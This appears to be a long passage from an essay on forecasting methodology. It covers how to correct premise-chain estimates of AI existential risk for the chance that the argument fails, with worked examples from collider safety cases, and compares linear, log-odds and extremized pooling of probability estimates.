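Their other evidence is the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, the raw rate was 6.3 per 100,000 papers. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

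More recent counts are higher. PubMed, which also indexes biomedical papers, added 24.5 million publications between 1999 and 2022, and journals retracted 14,717 of them, according to *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*. That is 6.0 per 10,000, nearly ten times the old raw rate. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making Sense of Retractions and Tackling Research Misconduct* (2024) gives 11.2 per 10,000 for 2022, three times the 2014 rate. Medical Brief reports that a *Nature* analysis put the 2022 rate above 20 per 10,000.

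But these counts include retractions for fraud, which Ord and colleagues set aside. They relied on a study that attributed 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 to honest error. Most of the later studies listed in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attribute roughly two thirds or more to misconduct. A 2012 study of 2,047 retracted articles, quoted in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, attributed only 21.3% to error. If that share held for the PubMed papers, journals would have retracted only about 1.3 per 10,000 for honest mistakes. The rise in retractions is therefore poor evidence that arguments made in good faith fail more often than they used to.

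None of these rates carries over to a premise chain about AI. Nobody can repeat the period up to 2070 the way scientists can try to repeat a biomedical experiment. Anyone can check the multiplication of six numbers in a minute, so nearly all the chance of failure lies in the theory and the model. For Carlsmith's chain, the theory includes the claim that advanced AI systems will have objectives and make plans in the relevant sense, and the model is his particular set of six steps. A failure chance of one in a thousand would mean that 999 out of 1,000 such chains had no serious faults, which is hard to believe when one careful reviewer's credences for the same six premises multiply to 30%. Most of the examples below use an invented failure chance of 30%.

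### The particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when critics worried about two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. The critics feared that a collision might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more strange matter, or a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. In 1999 physicists used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year of RHIC operation. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the argument. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing,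 far larger than the risk it was used to estimate.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case, which had ignored the observation selection effect in the Earth's survival. After correcting for this effect, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three successive arguments that black holes at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. Second, if they did not decay, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Third, if both of those arguments failed, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still rule out black holes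 that could consume the Earth quickly. Ord and colleagues praise this design because the reader needs a fallback only if all three arguments fail. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing have only a 1% chance of both failing.

They still thought the safety report should not settle the question. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the report's argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, which they considered too bold to assume without a substantive argument.

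A defender of the LHC could dispute that last step, because many mistakes in a proof that a machine is safe don't make the machine any less safe. Similarly, Ord and colleagues note that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. Whether a collider is like a pencil in this respect depends on how seriously one takes the speculative physics. The disagreement is about the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, and counting errors in published papers cannot settle that.

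### When the estimate is a few percent

Ord and colleagues say that the correction matters little when P(X | A) is moderately high. It might make the difference between 10% and 10.001%, whereas for a very unlikely event it might make the difference between 0.001% and 0.002%. In both cases they add 0.001 percentage points, which is what one gets from a failure chance of one in a thousand and a fallback of 1%. (Strictly, the 10% would fall to 9.991%, because the first term shrinks as well.)

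How much the fallback estimate (the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong) matters depends on the chance that the argument is wrong. If the argument gives an estimate of 10% and that chance is one in a thousand, a fallback of 100% raises the estimate only to 10.09%, and a fallback of zero lowers it only to 9.99%. If the chance is 30%, the same two fallbacks give 37% and 7%.

To see this in general, write c for the chain estimate and f for the fallback. Since P(A) = 1 − P(not-A), the formula becomes

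P(X) = c + P(not-A) × (f − c),

so the shift away from the chain estimate is

shift = P(not-A) × (f − c).

This formula has the same form as a linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends only on whether the fallback is above or below the chain estimate. The table applies the formula to a chain estimate of 5.1%, with invented failure chances and fallbacks.

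| Failure chance | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5.1% | Fallback 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 12.6% |

Even if Carlsmith's argument is probably flawed, the risk could be higher or lower than 5.1%. Doubt about an argument for danger is a reason to worry less only if the estimate someone would fall back on without the argument is lower than the one they doubt, although people often treat the doubt alone as reassuring.

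#### When the fallback term is the larger one

The fallback contributes more to the total than the chain does when P(not-A) × f is greater than P(A) × c. Dividing both sides by c and by P(not-A) gives

f / c > P(A) / P(not-A).

If the failure chance is 30%, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a chain estimate of 5.1%, the fallback therefore has to exceed 11.9%. A fallback of 20% meets the condition and contributes 6.0 percentage points of the combined 9.6%, while the chain contributes 3.6. In the one-in-a-billion report, the right-hand side is 999, and the fallback easily meets the condition because it is a million times the report's estimate.

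The fallback estimate cannot exceed 100%, so if the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the fallback term can be larger than the chain term only when the chain estimate is below about 0.1%. Ord and colleagues could therefore reasonably limit their concern to very unlikely events. If the chance of failure is 30%, the threshold rises to 43%, which is above most published estimates of AI catastrophe.

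A large fallback term does not always shift the estimate much. If the chain and the fallback both give 5.1% and the failure chance is 60%, the fallback term is larger than the chain's, but the combined estimate is still 5.1%.

#### Very low and very high estimates

The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 0.2%. Give that product a failure chance of 30% and a fallback of 5%, both invented, and the total is

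0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.64%,

about eight times the product. Any fallback above 0.47% would contribute more than the chain.

Now take somebody whose chain gives 95%, with the same failure chance and fallback. Their total is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%.

The correction raises the low estimate and lowers the high one, as Ord and colleagues note it should. A 95% chance of catastrophe leaves a 5% chance of avoiding it, which the correction raises to 32%. Of those 32 percentage points, 28.5 come from the possibility that the chain is wrong. So someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe needs to be very confident in the argument, just as someone with a tiny estimate does.

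### What failure means for a chain of credences

In logic, a *sound* argument is one whose premises are all true and whose conclusion follows from them. If A had that meaning here, P(X | A) would be 100% and P(A) would be 5.1%. The formula would then become the identity that makes the product a lower bound when a chain omits routes to catastrophe. To use 5.1% as P(X | A), we have to take A to mean only that the chain is usable as an estimate.

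People who mix up the two meanings count the same doubt twice. For example, a reader might think premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, is probably false, and so give the argument a 60% chance of failing. With a fallback of 1%, they get 2.6%. But Carlsmith put only 40% on premise 3, so his product already allows for a 60% chance that it is false. A reader who thinks 30% is a better credence should use that instead, which lowers the product to 3.9%, and keep the failure chance unchanged.

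P(not-A) should include only faults that the product doesn't already allow for. A chain may omit important routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith partly corrected for this by adding a percentage point or two, so a reader who uses his adjusted figure should count only the omissions that the adjustment doesn't cover. A chain's probabilities may also rest on a mistake about how its premises depend on one another, as in the invented example with sudden and gradual progress.

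Vague premises are harder to notice. "Much harder" in premise 3 could mean that an aligned system costs 20% more to build than a misaligned one, or ten times as much. A forecaster might have the larger gap in mind when giving premise 3 a credence of 40%, and the smaller one when estimating premise 4. The two estimates would then rest on different meanings of premise 3, so multiplying them would not give the probability that both premises are true.

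Finally, the credences may be miscalibrated, meaning that claims the forecaster gives a 40% chance come true either more or less often than 40% of the time. Small errors compound if they all go in the same direction. If each of Carlsmith's first five credences should have been a tenth higher (71.5% instead of 65%, for example), the correct product would be 8.3%.

These faults come in degrees, but the formula counts a chain as either usable or failed, so anyone using it has to choose how large a fault counts as failure. A product of 5.1% might still be useful if the right figure were 6%, but hardly if it were 40%. A strict standard raises the failure chance, but it also brings the fallback closer to the chain estimate, because many of the failures are then minor. For example, a 60% failure chance with an 8% fallback gives a combined estimate of 6.8%, and so does a 20% failure chance with a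 fallback of just under 14%. A looser standard leaves small faults in the chains that count as usable, and using 5.1% for those chains assumes that the small faults roughly cancel out.

### Finding a fallback probability

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* takes the fallback to be whatever the person believed before hearing the argument. He imagines that a model of election polls gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and that we know nothing else about the race. A confused political scientist or a software bug is far more likely than one in a billion, so we should be less confident than the model's figure. If the model is broken, we go back to the starting probability, which he sets at 50% for a two-candidate race. (In a footnote, he adds that incumbents in the US Congress actually win around 90% of the time.)

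He rejects the idea that errors in the model cancel out because its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If an insane person said an angel had given the incumbent the same odds, nobody would accept the figure on those grounds. Weak evidence should change our initial estimate only a little.

The same reasoning limits how far an argument can lower a probability. In online discussions of the LHC, some people used the cosmic-ray argument to put the risk as low as one in 10²⁵. Alexander replied that someone who is 99% sure of an argument can use it to cut a probability by a factor of at most 100, because the starting probability still applies in the 1% of cases where the argument is wrong. The simple cosmic-ray argument did have a flaw, since black holes from cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth while slower ones from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano needed the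 evidence from white dwarfs to fix it.

The same limit applies to the strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories*, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimist's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and that the probability of catastrophe is 5% if it is. The combined estimate is then about 0.5%, fifty times the original.

A forecaster has no obvious fallback probability of AI catastrophe to use if the premise-chain argument is wrong. Having only two possible outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, does not justify giving each 50%. The forecaster could use a direct estimate instead, preferably one written down before seeing the chain, so that the chain's product cannot anchor it. Even then, both estimates may rest on the same mistaken picture of AI.

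Reference classes can also supply the fallback estimate. Freitas-Groff's prior for extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, but the range shows roughly how much an uncertain fallback matters. If the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, a chain estimate of 5.1% becomes 3.6% with the lowest fallback and 8.6% with the highest, a factor of 2.4. A chain estimate of 0.2% becomes 0.14% or 5.1%, a factor of 36. A very rough fallback is therefore good enough for a forecaster with a moderate chain estimate, but the fallback largely determines the result when the chain estimate is very low.

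A third method is to ask how the argument would most likely fail. To use invented figures, a forecaster might decide that, if the chain fails, there is a 40% chance that it omitted important routes, a 30% chance that it misjudged the dependence between its premises and a 30% chance that AI systems won't have the kind of goals it assumes. If the risk in those three cases is 12%, 15% and 1%, the fallback is their weighted average, 9.6%. This method stops the forecaster from considering only the reassuring failures or only the frightening ones.

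#### Does the fallback need a fallback?

The reasoning that leads to a fallback could fail too. Ord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a higher-level argument. That argument could also fail, and so on without end.

A forecaster can still reach an answer. Suppose a chain and two fallback arguments each have a 30% chance of failing, independently. The chance that all three fail is 2.7%, so the forecaster's beliefs about that case can change the total by at most 2.7 percentage points. A forecaster whose estimate is around 5% can reasonably stop about there. Someone defending an estimate of 0.01% would need eight such arguments to bring the chance that they all fail below that figure.

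The assumption that the arguments fail independently is doubtful. If the chain fails because its author misunderstands AI, the author's other arguments are more likely to fail too. If each later argument has an 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 19%. A second argument from someone with a different picture of AI would reduce the chance that every argument fails more than several more from the same author would.

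### Must a fallback have evidence behind it?

A forecaster's fallback of 5% applies if the main argument for worrying fails, so a critic can ask what else supports it. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), where he criticises longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do. He thinks the case for longtermism rests on claims that are implausible to begin with and lack sufficient evidence, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk. Defenders sometimes respond that such a claim deserves a probability of at least, say, 1%, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad objects that they offer no substantial new evidence for the 1%.

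His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for a long time. In the versions behind the largest estimates of the future's value, the risk is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to give this combination of claims a probability of about 1%.

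He compares it with a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He might give that less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. People can invent such stories indefinitely, and because competing stories cannot all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. He therefore gives a strong claim about the far future a tiny probability by default, and thinks a higher one needs an argument. He adds that the problem gets worse when people rely on several such claims. Three independent claims that each have a 1% chance of being true have only a one in a million chance of all being true.

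Thorstad's targets include the philosopher Richard Chappell, whose *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) builds on Ord and colleagues. Chappell is concerned with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To use invented figures, if a model with 99% credence implies that a project would save ten lives, and one with 1% credence implies ten million, the expected number is about 100,000, nearly all of it from the unlikely model. So showing that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false doesn't show that little is at stake. Chappell makes an exception for cases where an equally credible possibility of great harm cancels out the benefit.

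Chappell replied in a comment under Thorstad's post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used 1% only as an illustration for readers with priors similar to his. He had not been trying to persuade someone who considers the probability negligible. He also finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. His original post had allowed that people may assign extremely low credences when they sincerely think them warranted, as he does with "Pascalian muggers", strangers who promise astronomical rewards in return for a small payment.

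Thorstad and Chappell therefore disagree less about the arithmetic than about which claims deserve a tiny prior. Thorstad is right that the formula doesn't justify setting the fallback P(X | not-A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, at 5% or even 0.1%, but Chappell is also right that an inconclusive case doesn't make it tiny.

Alexander's discussion of lotteries helps show where the disagreement lies. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion. We need not raise it in case we have misunderstood the lottery, because even if the draw is rigged, we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. Thorstad treats strong claims about the future like these tickets. On this view, when the argument for such a claim fails, its probability returns to almost zero.

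The comparison suits detailed stories better than the broad event a fallback covers. Existential catastrophe from AI could happen in many ways, so even if each specific story has a tiny probability, the total need not be tiny. But there are also many ways to avoid catastrophe, and the number of ways it could happen does not by itself justify 5%. A forecaster who chooses 5% still has to explain what supports it without the chain, perhaps what happened to other species when humans arrived, or the judgment of people who never relied on the chain.

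The choice of fallback matters proportionally more when the chain estimate is low. If the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, replacing a fallback of 5% with one of practically zero lowers Carlsmith's figure from 5.1% to 3.6%. For the superforecasters' product of 0.2%, the same change lowers the total from 1.6% to 0.14%.

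## Formulas for combining the estimates

A forecaster with a premise chain, a direct estimate and a reference class needs a rule for combining three probabilities into one. The examples below use Carlsmith's product of 5.1% for the chain and two invented figures, 20% for the direct estimate and 1% for the reference class. For simplicity, they treat all three as estimates of the same event. Common rules give results from about 1% to 10%, and a rule meant for independent evidence gives 57%.

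### The linear pool

A *linear pool* is a weighted average of probabilities. With equal weights, the three estimates give

(5.1% + 20% + 1%) / 3 = 8.7%.

This is exactly right if one of three models is correct, the forecaster doesn't know which, and each weight is the probability that the model in question is the correct one. The probability of a catastrophe C is then

P(C) = P(M₁) × P(C | M₁) + P(M₂) × P(C | M₂) + P(M₃) × P(C | M₃),

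where M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the models. The argument-failure formula is the same calculation with two models, the chain and the fallback. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes how statisticians use it for ordinary forecasts, where they can base each model's weight on how well it predicted past data. Nobody has such data for AI catastrophe, so the forecaster has to judge the weights.

The condition that exactly one model is correct is hard to meet. *Model mixing*, a text on combining models in nuclear physics, warns that this kind of averaging can mislead when the set doesn't contain a correct model. In its example, one model is mediocre everywhere, while another is perfect except at a single point, where it is wildly wrong. Because averaging scores each model over the whole range, it gives practically all the weight to the mediocre one. It would be better to use the second model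 everywhere except at the bad point. Similarly, a premise chain may be a good guide to the route it describes but no guide to other routes. A forecaster who thinks so should keep the chain for that route and estimate the others separately, because a single weight for the whole chain would discount it even where it is a good guide.

Equal weights in the example mean that each of the three estimates has a one in three chance of being the right one, in which case the other two can be ignored. Few people believe that about their own estimates. All three could also be wrong, and allowing for that requires a fourth term with its own weight and probability.

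A linear pool can never be lower than its highest estimate multiplied by that estimate's weight. Here the direct estimate is 20% and has a weight of one third, so the pool cannot fall below 6.7%, even if the chain and the reference class both gave zero. That floor is reasonable if the forecaster thinks the direct estimate has a one in three chance of being right, but it doesn't reflect any such belief if they chose equal weights only because they had no better idea.

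A commenter on the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrated the danger of averaging probabilities with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets an excellent investment. Another commenter replied with an example that uses the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the length of the sequence and get about 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says 1 in 10. Here the average is far too low, but it is much closer to the truth than the majority's estimate. A formula that uses only the ten probabilities gives the same answer in both cases.

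### The log-odds pool

A *log-odds pool* is a weighted average of log-odds, converted back into a probability. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds, which for three estimates is the cube root of the product of the three odds.

| Estimate | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise chain | 5.1% | 0.0537 | −2.92 |
| Direct estimate | 20% | 0.2500 | −1.39 |
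| Reference class | 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| Log-odds pool | 4.9% | 0.0514 | −2.97 |

The result is close to the chain's estimate because, on this scale, 5.1% is almost halfway between 1% and 20%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis on forming beliefs from limited information, explains why averaging log-odds makes sense. Suppose several forecasters start from the same prior and each learns something different. Evidence adds to log-odds, so each forecaster's log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the strength of their evidence. The average is therefore the prior log-odds plus the average strength of the evidence.

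Neyman gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a probability of 0.04%, with 49.98% for each of the others. A second person does the same for the second bed. Together they have almost proved that the monster is under the third bed, but a linear pool still gives that bed only 49.98%. A log-odds pool gives it about 95%, because a near-zero estimate from one person lowers the pooled probability much more than it does in a linear pool.

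Linear and log-odds pooling usually give similar answers when the probabilities are nearer 50%. Neyman also imagines three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives 35%, and averaging the log odds gives 31%.

#### The veto of a tiny estimate

Now suppose the forecaster picks a different reference class, and its estimate is 0.01% instead of 1%.

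| Reference class | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001% | 8.4% | 0.24% |
| 0% | 8.4% | 0% |

Each hundredfold cut in one of the three estimates reduces the pooled odds by a factor of about 4.6, the cube root of 100, so a low enough estimate can bring the result arbitrarily close to zero. A single estimate of 0% or 100% sets the result to that value regardless of the others, but if one estimate is 0% and another is 100%, the result is undefined.

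Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has compared pooling rules, considers this sensitivity an advantage. In his example, an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with more information gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. It takes a lot of evidence to move from one of the insider's figures to the other, but the linear pool is about 5% in both cases. The log-odds pool is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

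*Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes the assumption that an extreme probability must come from strong evidence. For example, two people might forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One thinks every sequence is equally likely, so gives each a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Anyone would give the tiny figure for an ordinary coin, but the person who says 10% must know something unusual. The post adds that log odds have no limits, so a single unreliable source can move their average by any amount, whereas it can move an average of many probabilities only a little.

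This objection is serious for AI catastrophe. A reference-class estimate of 0.01% might come from a list of asteroids and supernovae that has little to do with AI, yet in the log-odds pool it would cut the combined estimate by more than three quarters. Someone who uses this rule should check what supports the lowest estimate before pooling. The median is less exposed to this problem. It is 5.1% for all four reference-class figures in the table, but it is this stable because it discards information about how far away the other estimates are.

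The post also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log-odds. If one adviser puts the probability of a disaster at 3% and another at 0.01%, the expected loss depends almost entirely on whether the first adviser is right. Averaging the two estimates in log-odds gives about 0.18%, which could lead to much less protection than a 50% chance that the risk is 3% would justify.

### Updating, and dividing up the event

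Most of the theoretical case for the log-odds pool rests on *external Bayesianity*. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes this, roughly, as the property that updating each forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. This holds only if the forecasters agree about how strong the evidence is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new observation doubles the odds of all three estimates, to give 9.7%, 33.3% and 2.0%.

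| Rule, with equal weights | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Linear pool | 16.0% | 15.0% |

The log-odds pool passes the test because adding 0.69 to each of the three log-odds adds 0.69 to their average. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that such pools are externally Bayesian if their weights sum to one, and cites a proof that no other rule in a broad family is.

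However, a forecaster can fix the linear pool by updating its weights as well as the estimates. If the weights are the probabilities that each model is correct, the new observation should change them. An observation that points towards catastrophe is more probable under the model that puts catastrophe at 20% than under the one that puts it at 1%. Updating the weights raises the direct estimate's weight from 33.3% to 36.8%, and the pool of the updated estimates becomes 16.0%, the same as pooling first and then updating. The discrepancy in the table came from keeping the weights fixed. External Bayesianity with fixed weights therefore has a drawback, because it requires the forecaster to learn nothing from the observation about which estimate deserves more trust.

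The log-odds pool has a different inconsistency that is harder to repair. Suppose the forecaster divides existential catastrophe into extinction and other kinds, with these invented figures.

| Estimate | Extinction | Other existential catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise chain | 1.1% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Direct estimate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Reference class | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Linear pool | 4.0% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
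| Log-odds pool | 2.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% |

In the last row, the parts add up to 3.8%, but the total is 4.9%. If the forecaster instead pooled all the outcomes at once, including no catastrophe, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, the total would be 3.9%. But then asking a more detailed question would change the probability of catastrophe, even without any new information about AI.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula can pass both tests, and mentions that the statistician Dennis Lindley and others criticised the tests themselves. They argued that a pooled forecast is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. That is a fair defence when a government pools a committee's views, but it works less well when a forecaster combines their own three estimates and means to adopt the result as their credence.

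### What the forecasting data show

Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of the odds as the default, mainly because of its record on questions with known answers. He relies on a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, who pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The log-odds pool was more accurate than the linear pool or the median. An older experiment, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the two pools, but it used probabilities between 5% and 95%, where the two tend to agree.

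Sevilla later tested the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, building on another forum user's analysis. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The score here is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
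|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Log-odds pool, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Log-odds pool, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The log-odds pool beat the linear pool in both columns. But the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of pool, since a linear pool with more weight on recent forecasts did better than a log-odds pool with equal weights.

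This evidence is better than theory alone, but it is weak for the very small probabilities that matter here. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the Brier total and a forecast of 0.01% adds 0.00000001. Both are practically zero, so Brier scores provide almost no evidence about whether a rule should answer 1% or 0.01%. A logarithmic score separates such forecasts better because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. The log-odds pool also beat the linear pool on that score, but ordinary forecasting questions include few events as improbable as 0.01%.

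*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) mathematically connects the choice of pool to the choice of score. If two forecasts are 10% and 50%, the linear pool is 30%. Compared with picking one of the forecasts at random, it improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other answer guarantees as much. For the logarithmic score, the log-odds pool of 25% guarantees the largest improvement. Someone who thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% is important therefore has a reason to prefer the log-odds pool. The Metaculus results suggest that it may also be the better choice on ordinary questions.

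Sevilla's default rule is meant for combining the opinions of people who have each already considered everything they know. He makes an exception for estimates from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and recommends averaging those probabilities. Estimates from a premise chain and a reference class aren't such opinions, but they don't quite come from mutually exclusive models either, so his advice doesn't settle how to combine them.

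### Extremizing

*Extremizing* means pushing a pooled forecast further from a starting point, usually 50%, by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than one. The two pushed rows in the Metaculus table were calculated this way.

Making the average more extreme can be sensible because averaging treats evidence as if everyone had seen the same thing. In Neyman's example, a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and two people forecast the next flip. If each has watched one earlier flip land heads, each should say two thirds. That is also the right combined forecast if they watched the same flip. If they watched different flips, they saw two heads between them, and the right combined forecast is three quarters, which is higher than either individual forecast. Both kinds of pool give two thirds in both cases.

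Satopää and colleagues found that the best extremizing factor for their geopolitical questions was between 1.16 and 3.92. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a log-odds pool with some extremizing is among the best methods known. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor from theory, assuming that each additional forecast adds less information than the one before. Their factor is about 1.73 for large groups.

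Others doubt that these results will carry over to new questions. Anyone who picks the best factor after seeing the answers can make a set of forecasts look better, unless the forecasters were already perfectly calibrated. The user whose analysis Sevilla built on pointed out that Metaculus forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020, by the site's own measure, and 4% afterwards. Extremizing corrects for underconfidence, so a factor fitted to the early questions could make forecasts on later ones worse. In an early test on Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score, while a factor of about 1.5 improved it.

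#### Away from what?

For small probabilities, the choice of starting point matters more than the factor. For example, pushing the log-odds pool of 4.9% away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 changes its log-odds from −2.97 to −4.45 and lowers the estimate to 1.2%. But if the forecaster's prior was 1%, then 4.9% is already a move upwards, and pushing it further from the prior by the same factor raises it to 10.4%.

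On Metaculus, Sevilla got his best results by pushing forecasts away from 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved "yes". He acknowledged that this was partly cheating, since he had taken the 36% from the questions he was testing. No such share exists for AI catastrophe. In the example, 10.4% is also the log-odds pool of the chain and direct estimates alone. The reference class had a third of the weight, and pushing away from its 1% by a factor of 1.5 exactly cancels that weight, so the extremizing only removes the reference-class estimate.

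#### Estimates from the same person

The argument for extremizing depends on different people having different information. If the chain and the direct estimate were independent updates from a shared prior of 1%, the forecaster should apply both in full. The chain's odds are 5.3 times the prior odds, and the direct estimate's are 24.75 times. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by both factors gives odds of about 1.33 to 1, or 57%.

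Hardly anyone who had made these three estimates would believe 57%. The same person made the chain and the direct estimate, drawing on the same papers and imagining the same future, so treating the two as independent would count the same information twice. Sevilla says he wouldn't extremize one person's predictions from different approaches.

Plain averaging can fail for the same reason. If the site manager of a building that is running late has already read the planner's calculation and the firm's old files, his estimate reflects both, and the best combined estimate is his. In the AI example, if the direct estimate of 20% took full account of the chain and the reference class, 20% would be the right answer, and both the linear pool and the log-odds pool would be too low. Relatedly, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* recommends the log-odds pool when the person combining the forecasts can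 be certain that some of the experts used distinct data.

A simulation described in a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that overlap alone doesn't rule out the log-odds pool. In it, all the forecasters watch the same gradually changing process, but each stops watching at a random moment. Whoever stopped last knows everything the others know, so it would be best to copy that person's forecast. Nobody knows who that was, but extreme forecasts tend to come from people who watched longer. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities for many settings of the simulation, and the commenter saw no reason to extremize. Whether this helps with AI catastrophe depends on whether a forecaster's most extreme estimate is also the best informed. A reference-class estimate of 0.01% often uses the least information about AI.

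A forecaster can also give less weight to estimates that overlap. A lesson on *combining forecasts* describes someone who used several reference classes to predict how an autobiography would rank. One class was contained in another, so the forecaster gave it less weight, which moved the answer from 34% to 36%. A colleague improved the forecast far more by considering how well autobiographies usually do and how warmly readers had received this one. The colleague's answer was well above 50% and turned out to be right.

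### Bayesian adjustment

The rules so far treat the estimates alike except for their weights. A *Bayesian adjustment* instead starts from a prior and corrects it using the premise chain, which it treats as a noisy measurement.

Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to charity evaluation in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He begins with the example that most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over 5 stars from 3 reviews. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three perfect reviews then gets 4.0, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.7. The imaginary reviews serve the same purpose as the imaginary cases in Laplace's rule.

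An estimate of a charity's impact has no number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of its error. Suppose the prior and the measurement error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best combined estimate is then an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error). For log-odds, this is

adjusted log-odds = prior + w × (chain − prior),

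where w = (prior variance) / (prior variance + chain variance).

A prior of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, and a chain estimate of 5.1% has log-odds of −2.92. If both have the same standard error, w is one half and the adjusted log-odds are −3.76, or a probability of 2.3%. If the chain's standard error is twice the prior's, its variance is four times as large, so w is one fifth and the adjusted estimate is 1.4%. If the chain's standard error is half the prior's, w is four fifths and the adjusted estimate is 3.7%.

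This adjustment is a log-odds pool whose weights come from the standard errors. If the forecaster adds the direct estimate as a second measurement and all three standard errors are equal, the result is again 4.9%. This is far below 57% because the adjustment treats the chain and the direct estimate as measurements that don't yet take the prior into account, whereas the 57% calculation assumed that they already did.
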